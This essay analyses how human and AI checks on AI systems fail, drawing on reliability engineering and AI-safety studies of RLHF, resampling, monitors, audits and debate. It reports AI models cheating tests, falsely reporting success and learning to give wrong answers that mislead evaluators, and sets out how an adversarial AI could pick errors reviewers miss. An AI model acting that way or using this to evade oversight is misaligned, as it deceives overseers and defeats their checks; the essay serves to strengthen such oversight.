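*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an incident that shows how a common cause can silence a weaker check. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines over Europe. The tanks that fed them were empty, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. Two computers were responsible for moving fuel between the tanks. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but a fault in that computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps.

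A simpler device measured the fuel levels separately and could warn when they fell too low. The warning computer used its signal only if both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the system's designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more accurately. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the simpler device always be able to trigger the warning.

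Deferring to the more accurate judge was reasonable on average here, but it made the weaker check useless when it was needed. The same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer left a faulty computer in charge and suppressed the alarm. An organisation that lets an AI decide which human objections deserve attention would run the same risk.

### A simple channel behind a complex one

The warning device could have helped because its job was much simpler than the main computers' job. Littlewood and Rushby show that simplicity can justify multiplying two small probabilities even when ordinary independence does not hold.

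Their main example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is simple and hard-wired, and either can shut the reactor down. Write p_A for the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs it, and p_B for the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

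P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The second number, p_B, is the probability that the simple channel has a fault, rather than the rate at which it fails. The channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever happens on a particular day. So once we know p_A and p_B, learning that the complex channel has failed today doesn't change the probability that the simple one is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the two fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. They add another one in 100,000 for common causes, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, for a total of about two in 100,000.

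In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) relax the demanding requirement that the simple channel be perfect. They allow it to be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails so rarely that nobody would expect to see a failure in the system's lifetime. For a reactor that needs its protection system 100 times in 50 years, they suggest a limit of about one failure in 10,000 demands. Allowing for these rare failures raises the bound by at most that amount.

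The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies similar reasoning to systems that have to keep running. A complex controller with better performance normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly stands by. Decision logic monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

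Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is easy to verify. The programmer runs the fast program first and passes its output to the slow one, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, a bug in it can slow the process down but can't cause the final list to be sorted incorrectly.

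Here a weaker component makes a stronger one safer. The simple controller would fly an aircraft less well than the complex one, but it never has to choose better manoeuvres. It needs only a safe state to return to, and the decision logic needs a reliable way to detect when the system is approaching the limit.

A person's check can have some of the same features. A nurse who confirms a patient's identity before an operation doesn't need more surgical skill than the surgeon. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments can refuse any transfer above a fixed limit without understanding the agent's business strategy. In both cases, the person checks a narrow condition against direct evidence, and stopping is usually safe. Littlewood and Rushby advise that monitors should watch the safety of the whole system, because mistakes are often in the detailed requirements for its parts. A person following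 this advice would, for example, check how much fuel is in the tanks rather than whether the AI followed its refuelling procedure.

The comparison fails when the person has to repeat the AI's whole task, such as reading a scan or reviewing a large change to a program, because the person is then a second complex channel with hard cases of their own. Even on a narrow task, a person who understands the rule perfectly will sometimes fail to apply it. Suppose the AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 cases and there is a 1% chance that the person has misunderstood the rule. A simple machine with the same chance of a fault would keep joint failures to one in 100,000. If the person also overlooks 2% of violations, the rate is about three in 100,000, and if boredom makes them overlook 20%, it is about 21 in 100,000. These figures assume that the person's lapses are independent of the AI's failures,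 which the bound does not guarantee for a person.

When someone can state a condition exactly, it is usually better for a person to choose the limit and a short program to enforce it. People seem more useful for conditions that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as whether an email would humiliate its recipient.

### The person as part of the system

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the difficulty models to a person and a machine together. Their case was a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient. (Later trials of AI in cancer screening have tested more capable systems.)

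The first model follows the intended procedure, in which the reader examines the X-ray alone and then looks at the program's marks. The pair misses a cancer if neither detects it, or if at least one detects it and the reader then dismisses it. Suppose the program fails to detect 10% of cancers, the reader fails to detect 20%, and the reader wrongly dismisses 10% of those that either has detected. If these errors are independent, the pair misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8% of cancers. If the same cancers are hard for both to detect, so that both fail on 7% instead of 2%, the pair misses 16.3%.

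Most of the misses in the independent case come from the reader's final judgement, which has no backup. A human check on an AI has a similar weak point, because noticing that something looks wrong doesn't help if the person then decides the AI must have had a good reason.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers really keep the two steps apart, or that the program's marks leave the reader's own search unchanged. Their second model therefore makes no such assumption. It only separates the cases in which the machine succeeds from those in which it fails:

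P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails).

Here the person's decision is final, so the whole system fails whenever the person does. The probability that the person fails when the machine fails is one minus the conditional catch rate, and it can change when the machine changes. Suppose the program misses 10% of cancers, and the reader misses 15% of the cancers it marks and 40% of those it doesn't. The system misses 17.5% of cancers. A new version of the program misses only 5%, which would reduce the system's misses to 16.25% if the reader behaved as before. But if the reader comes to treat an unmarked X-ray as a healthy one and now misses 70% of unmarked cancers, the system misses 17.75%, slightly more than it did with the old program.

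Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that terms like "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of what happens when operators fail to react because a computer raised no alarm. If the computer's alarms are usually right, the absence of an alarm is evidence that nothing is wrong, and a sensible person will give it some weight. Operators can therefore catch fewer problems without neglecting their duties.

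### When a second check makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can reduce safety. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear facilities after the September 2001 attacks, and he describes three ways this can backfire.

An extra safeguard can itself cause a failure that defeats the others. In 1966, a metal plate came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate late to make the reactor safer. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the other side, though intelligent adversaries need separate treatment. A human check on an AI can also cause problems, as when Waymo's cars waited in traffic for staff to answer them.

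Sagan's second concern is shirking. People who know that others are watching for the same problem may watch less carefully. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors alone, and their misses are independent, they should catch 84% together. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 35%, they catch 58% together, slightly less than one careful reviewer. A single reviewer may also relax because an AI is checking.

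The third is overconfidence, where people take more risk because they believe the extra safeguard protects them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers had taken comfort in a second rubber seal behind the first in each joint of its booster rockets. The launch went ahead in unusually cold weather, which stiffened both seals.

A weak check is especially easy to cancel out in this way. If reviewers catch a share c of an AI's errors, the check stops being a benefit once people rely on it enough to accept an error rate 1/(1 − c) times as high as they otherwise would. The error rate would have to double if reviewers catch half of all errors, but rise by only about 5.3% if they catch 5%. A company could easily allow an increase of 5.3% by shortening its tests before release.

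These mechanisms are possibilities, and their strength varies from case to case. Littlewood and Rushby note that the diverse software in Airbus's flight control systems has had enormous use with apparently no critical failure. Each program was also built to a very high standard, so this record doesn't prove that diversity was responsible, but it suggests that redundancy need not make engineers careless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, regulators certified the A320 family and its larger relatives without relying on software diversity, which was only an additional reason for confidence. A developer could treat human review the same way, setting the standard for releasing an AI as if nobody would check its work.

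## When errors are selected to pass the check

Engineers who model redundant programs treat the inputs as determined by outside conditions, such as weather or air traffic, which don't favour cases where both programs fail. A person checking an AI often can't rely on this, because their verdicts can influence which errors appear next. Reviewers might catch half of an AI's errors on average, but if selection then favours the errors they miss, they will catch less than half.

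This can happen in three ways. A developer may train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes the errors they notice. A user may keep asking for new attempts until a reviewer approves one. Or an adversary may choose errors that reviewers are likely to miss. (Errors can also become rare or subtle without any selection, which is a separate problem.)

### Training away the errors people notice

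Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on a set of tasks, 50 of them obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. The developer trains the AI until it no longer makes those 50 errors, and the reviewers check its work again.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers catch | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
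| After one round | 5 | 45 | 9 | 18% | 41 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 11% | 36.5 |

The catch rate falls towards 10%. This does not necessarily mean more harm, because the AI also makes fewer errors, and the number that get past the reviewers falls from 50 to 36.5. The danger is that people underestimate how many errors remain. After one round, the reviewers catch nine errors. A manager who still believed they caught half would conclude that nine others had got through, when the real number was 41.

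The example assumes that training turns each of the 50 errors that reviewers caught into a right answer. The AI might instead learn to avoid whatever reviewers object to, and replace some obvious errors with subtle ones. If a share s of the 50 become subtle errors, then 41 + 45s errors get past the reviewers after one round. This is more than the original 50 if s is above 20%. At 20%, the AI's total errors fall from 100 to 60, but 50 still get past the reviewers.

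*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of replacement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second "reward model" that predicts their ratings. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

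| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model that imitates evaluators on this task | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, reward model that imitates general preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models barely became more accurate. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop can't come from easy questions disappearing. Wrong answers to the same questions had become harder to recognise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540).

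Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious flaw in the story experiments. The training software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. This left sounding right as almost the only way to get a higher reward. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model and prompts as well as on the missing text.

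They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions. Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers shorten texts during training, and that real reviewers don't have time to check long documents either.

The experiments seem to describe different situations. Wen's models had little chance of learning the right answers, and their wrong answers became more convincing, whereas the model with full stories could learn the right answers and mostly did. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of the net effect. If 51% of answers are wrong and evaluators accept 46.7% of those, 24% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. After the corrected training, 28% of answers are wrong. Even if evaluators accepted 70.2% of those, as they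 did after Wen's training, only 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. Training on human approval is therefore most worrying where the AI can't learn the task, or where the people giving the feedback can't tell whether it has.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect on the style of answers. RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test on product recommendations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements. These are measures of misleading language, not of how many wrong answers a reviewer would catch.

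Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extend the concern to AI agents that do safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Developers hope such agents will help establish whether the next, more capable AI is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Some of the research involves questions on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human feedback then rewards work that looks right, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers overlook.

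They also expect agents to make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. This complicates the case for a weaker human check. Having a reviewer whose errors differ from the agent's helps only if the reviewer can recognise the agent's errors, and a reviewer may not think to look for mistakes that a human would never make.

The agents' research may also share hidden assumptions. Suppose each of ten papers, on its own, would double the odds that a new model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers raise the probability to 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that the other nine add no evidence beyond the first, the probability rises only to 67%. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes a mistake like this, but a developer that wrongly believes a dangerous AI is safe may release it before that happens.

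The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. They do cite findings that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Asking again until someone approves

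Selection can also happen without training. Suppose an AI's attempts at a difficult task are right 10% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the reviewer accepts 90 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so a third of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the AI makes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that the reviewer accepts, and w the share of wrong attempts that the reviewer accepts. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is

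(pt / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N), where a = pt + (1 − p)w.

Here a is the share of all attempts that the reviewer accepts, 27% in the example. As N grows, the second factor approaches one, so the chance approaches its ceiling of pt/a, or one third.

| Attempts allowed | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | Reviewer accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 40.7% | 38.9% |
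| 10 | 31.9% | 63.8% | 4.3% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

The reviewer rejects 80% of wrong attempts in every row, but each rejection leads to another attempt, so the user's chance of getting a wrong answer rises from 18% to 67% as more attempts are allowed. Each extra attempt adds two wrong answers for every right one, so it is worth making only if a right answer does more than twice as much good as a wrong answer does harm. Capping the number of attempts can therefore make people safer even if the reviewer doesn't improve.

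Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that programming tests impose the same kind of ceiling. They had language models write solutions to short programming tasks until one passed the standard tests, then applied a much more thorough set. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models in that comparison, even if attempts were free.

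They also found that the share of accepted solutions that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks. The same would happen with a capable AI and a human reviewer. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time on nine tenths of tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and the reviewer accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, as before. Answers that the reviewer accepts at the first attempt are wrong 2.4% of the time, rising to 13% at the second attempt and 41% at the third. An organisation should therefore record rejected attempts and show them to whoever relies on the final answer.

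Better models make fewer errors, but the same tests may catch a smaller share of them. In one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is still more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Both findings can hold because weaker models write so many more wrong programs.

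Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. A third of one model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar shows that extra verdicts lower the ceiling for a task whenever they raise acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. But on difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and the results improved.

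The voting rule for human reviewers matters for the same reason. If three reviewers each catch 10% of subtle errors independently, a majority vote catches only 2.8%. Letting any one objection block the answer catches 27%, but causes more false alarms.

### A deliberate adversary

An adversary might be a person who has gained control of an AI agent, or an AI whose aims conflict with its developer's. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, an adversary who knows this will make only subtle errors. The chance of stopping the adversary then depends on the catch rate for the type of error reviewers are most likely to miss, not on the 50% average. Raising the catch rate for obvious errors to 99% would improve the average without hindering this adversary. Raising the rate for subtle errors to 20% would double the chance of stopping an attack.

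Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that whether a second defence helps against an attacker depends on the attack. They are replying to the many security specialists who have doubted that it helps, because whoever can defeat one defence can presumably defeat another like it. Their example is the internet's 13 root servers, which were meant to keep the service running as long as any one of them worked. If each server has its own password, an attacker has to guess 13 passwords. If all of them have the same hidden flaw, the other 12 add very little protection. If damage to one server can spread to the rest, having 13 gives the attacker more ways in.

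They then apply the difficulty models from software engineering to programs that detect break-ins and calculate joint misses separately for each type of attack. The attacker controls how common each type is, so testers should report miss rates by type rather than only for an average mixture.

This can favour a weaker human check over a second AI. Suppose an AI monitor watches an agent for two types of attack, and its owner can add either a similar AI monitor or a person. If misses within each type are independent, the results are:

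| | Each AI monitor misses | Person misses | Both AI monitors miss | AI monitor and person both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 5% | 70% | 0.25% | 3.5% |
| Type 2 | 60% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| Equal mixture | 32.5% | 40% | 18.1% | 4.8% |

The person misses more attacks on average than either AI monitor. But an attacker who always uses the most promising type of attack gets past two AI monitors 36% of the time, and past one AI monitor and a person only 6% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini also give a bound that doesn't require independence. A pair never misses more attacks of a given type than its better member does, so the AI monitor and the person together miss at most 5% of the first type and 10% of the second, far below the 60% that the AI monitor misses alone.

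Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing defences that are each strong where the others are weak. Applied to human oversight, it would mean finding out what the AI monitors miss and giving people the training and information to look for it. The method protects only against types of attack that someone has thought to test. If the AI monitor and the person each miss a third type 90% of the time, an attacker who finds it succeeds in 81% of attempts, or more if the two tend to miss the same attempts.

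### Random audits and checks kept out of training

An organisation can set a minimum catch rate for every type of error, including types it hasn't thought of, by thoroughly examining a random sample of cases. Suppose inspectors examine 10% of an AI's actions, chosen at random after the event, and find 95% of the errors in them. Every harmful action has a 9.5% chance of being found, whatever its type. If ordinary reviewers also catch 10% of subtle errors, the combined catch rate for those errors is about 19%.

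The choice of cases to audit has to be unpredictable. If the inspectors always examined the same kinds of case, an adversary could expect to go undetected in all others. Random audits work much better against repeated harm than against a single disaster. If each harmful act has a 19% chance of being detected, an adversary who acts 20 times will almost certainly be caught at least once, but one who needs to act only once will probably succeed. If the audit comes after the action, it is also too late to prevent irreversible harm from that action.

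Audits also correct the mistaken estimates that selection produces. After one round of training in the first example, 41 errors got past the reviewers, but the manager expected nine. Auditing a random tenth of the approved outputs would find about four errors, which suggests roughly 40 overall. Only an examination that doesn't depend on the original reviewers' judgement can reveal the underestimate.

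Another safeguard is to keep some checks out of training. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer whose methods produce an aligned AI (one that does what people intend) 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every AI that fails and trains a new one by another method, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains an AI to pass the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned AI pass, the probability of alignment probably stays near 10%, because passing is then little evidence of alignment.

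The 50% figure assumes that each new method has a separate chance of working. A commenter objected that alignment may be either easy, in which case many methods work, or hard, in which case almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the methods work and a 90% chance that none do. An AI that passes at the first attempt is then aligned half the time. But if the first AI fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, its chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps retrying until an AI passes therefore learns very little from the pass.

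MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually use test results to choose what to try next, so even a check that stays out of training gradually loses some of its value. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, and that some checks are more useful in training than kept out of it. This seems right for human review too. Reviewers' corrections can make an AI much better, and a developer who never used them would leave obvious errors in place. But the verdicts of some reviewers should stay out of training so that the developer can still measure what the other reviewers miss.

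### Debate with a fallible judge

AI debate is a proposal for making a weaker judge harder to fool. One AI defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and they narrow their dispute to a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses random sampling to guarantee a minimum chance of catching such errors. In its example, an AI called Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her conclusion. The conclusion is true if a majority do. If it is false, she must have misrepresented at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites in support. A second AI, Bob, picks one of the cited papers at random and so has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misrepresented one, wherever she has placed them. Ten such picks would find one at least 94% of the time.

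The guarantee depends on the margin. If Alice said that 50 of 99 papers supported her, being wrong about one would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

When the papers also have to be broken down into smaller claims, the chance of finding a falsehood shrinks at each level. With three levels like the first example, that chance is at least one in 64 per debate, so about 290 debates would give a 99% chance of finding a falsehood. With 99 claims at each step, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

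Li and colleagues treat the person's judgement as the standard of truth for the final claim. Sampling can bring a false claim to the person's attention without helping them recognise that it's false. If people see through only 10% of false claims of a certain kind, Bob's one-in-four chance becomes one in 40. Repeating the debate doesn't help if people miss the same false claims every time.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem, and suggests letting debaters block questions that they expect people to get wrong. In one version, a debater called Bob may overwrite the person's answers on a set of questions he picks, up to a small share of all questions, say 1%. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, his opponent Alice could win only with an argument that would survive human errors on any 1% of questions. The rule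 therefore covers the worst case up to that limit, in which an adversary chooses the questions that people get wrong.

Choosing the limit is difficult. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but a debate may lead to unusual questions, and people could be wrong on most of those. The rule may also be too strict. If all the questions relevant to a narrow topic fit inside Bob's allowance, even an honest Alice couldn't win. Estimating how often people are wrong requires better answers to compare theirs with. A larger team with more time could supply these for a sample of questions, though it might share some of the same mistaken beliefs.

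Some experimental evidence supports using people as the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which involved 507 people, debates helped human judges correct their prior beliefs. Weaker language models did not improve comparably in most settings, and sometimes became less accurate. A person may therefore be a better judge of a debate than a weaker AI. But training the debaters on people's verdicts would also reward arguments that merely convince people, so developers would need some judges whose verdicts were never used in training.

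## Tests of people and AI on the same questions

A weaker human judge is most useful when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Researchers can measure how much the mistakes differ by giving people and an AI the same questions, keeping their answers separate, and scoring both against answers known to be correct.

Shi and colleagues ran the largest known test of this kind on tasks that resemble AI oversight. In July and August 2026, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer became the "committee" verdict. Other groups answered with AI suggestions. The main AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each question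 five times, and its most common answer became its verdict.

### What the people caught

The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%.

| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **Sonnet wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Someone who always picked the right answer when either a committee or Sonnet had it would score 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet. But the committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

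The 78.0% also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, so perfect selection between Sonnet and a coin would score about 83%. To see whether people's objections contain real information, we have to compare the conditional catch rate with the false alarm rate. Over all questions, people caught 37% of Sonnet's errors and contradicted 24% of its right answers. The scores on the 3,163 questions set aside for testing imply very different rates for different tasks:

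| Task | Sonnet's errors that people got right | Sonnet's right answers that people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this task? | 51 of 111 (46%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |
| Factual questions that need a web search | 24 of 45 (53%) | 26 of 195 (13%) |
| Which statements about a culture are true? | 134 of 334 (40%) | 156 of 893 (17%) |
| Did an AI assistant deceive its user? | 55 of 198 (28%) | 54 of 173 (31%) |
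| Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 70 of 192 (36%) | 100 of 220 (45%) |

People were slightly less accurate than Sonnet on the factual and cultural questions, but their objections to its answers were still good evidence that it had made an error. On the questions about deception and user preferences, an objection was, if anything, weak evidence that Sonnet was right.

Some of the human advantage on cultural questions arose because Sonnet sometimes marked several statements as true, although each question listed four and almost always exactly one was true. In cases where only people or only Sonnet answered correctly, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked several statements. When it had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Telling Sonnet to choose a single statement might therefore remove many of these errors without a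 human check.

The robot tasks are better evidence for a human check. On instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, the human committees refused 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones that Sonnet accepted. A human veto would have stopped about three dangerous actions for every useful one it blocked. That ratio would be much worse in an ordinary home, where nearly all instructions are safe. The committees were also more accurate than Sonnet on these tasks (84.7% against 78.3%), so the result doesn't show whether a weaker judge can usefully check a stronger one.

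### Why choosing between the answers gained so little

Independent errors are less valuable than they look, because they produce false alarms as well as catches. Write C for the share of questions that both sides get wrong, minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Then

share on which only the person is right = P(person right) × P(AI wrong) − C,

share on which only the AI is right = P(AI right) × P(person wrong) − C.

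In this test, C was about 9%. Reducing it to zero would raise the first share from 12.7% to 21.7% and the second from 15.5% to 24.5%. If each side's overall accuracy stays the same, every extra catch comes with an extra false alarm. This helps only someone who can tell catches from false alarms, or for whom a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

Shi and colleagues tested routing, in which a rule chooses the AI's answer or the person's for each question, usually by comparing confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after the fact, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. That comparison is demanding because the better source was sometimes the human committee. Over all test questions, following whichever side was more consistent raised accuracy from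 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. Perfect selection would have reached 79.1%.

Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to do much better. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, the second AI in the test, and 64% for the committees, whose confidence was measured by how much their members agreed.

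Confidence also fails to identify some of the most important errors. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee had the right one. The routing rule broke ties in the AI's favour, so it accepted the dangerous instructions. A rule trained on Gemini's answers always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected.

Another approach had a model read each question and use patterns from an earlier study to predict whether people or the AI would do better. On average, this approach scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored 4.6 points higher on one deception dataset and 6.9 lower on cultural questions. Knowing where people outperformed an AI in one study was therefore a poor guide to where they would do so in the next.

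### What happened when people saw AI suggestions

Two other groups answered the same questions with AI help. One group saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short argument but no confidence score. For the other, Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with subtasks, but people caught far fewer errors.

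| | AI's errors that people caught | AI's right answers that people contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Checking Sonnet, no help | 37% | 24% |
| Checking Sonnet, with its candidate answers | 21% | 16% |
| Checking Gemini, no help | 36% | 22% |
| Checking Gemini, with its subtasks | 22% | 11% |

With either kind of help, people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without help, they contradicted about 1.2 of Sonnet's right answers for each error they caught. That rose to 1.5 with the candidate answers, so their objections became less reliable. Objections to Gemini's answers became more reliable with the subtasks, as the number fell from 1.1 to 0.9.

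Offering alternatives did little to help people reject an AI's wrong first choice. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% of the time on user preferences. The subtasks left people little to do, since Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on cultural questions.

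In one example, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip but had not acted on it directly. The reference answer is "honest" because the report discloses the tip, and all three unassisted people agreed. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted group.

These comparisons don't establish that the suggestions caused the change. The groups took part in separate studies, and there is no record of random assignment. Some of the harm may also have come from poor suggestions. The assistants could not search the web, unlike the versions of Sonnet and Gemini that answered the factual questions on their own. Candidate answers lowered human accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points. Still, the drop in catches appeared with two different AIs and two forms of help.

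The choice of questions limits the results more seriously. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves nothing for people to add. They rejected a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8% on it. The results therefore describe an AI that is wrong about a third of the time, and the catch rates could be quite different for one that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

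The reviewers were crowd workers recruited online, and specialists might catch more. Some reference answers are also doubtful. The user-preference task left out earlier parts of the conversation that the original user had seen. When a reference answer is wrong and reviewers make the same mistake, their error counts as a human catch.

### Other questions and other people

In a May 2026 study, Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger gap between people and AI. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the majority answer from three or more people was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies that the majority caught about 29% of the AI's errors. But it was also wrong on about 40% of the questions the AI got right, or roughly three questions for every AI error it caught.

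Combining the two sources raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, about four questions out of 952. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real. The best rules for combining them used the AI's answer almost every time. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

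People and AI seemed to notice different kinds of deception. People recognised manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical sabotage inside routine work. Splitting these tasks into subtasks didn't help, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For a chat about gardening, for example, people received only questions about gardening.

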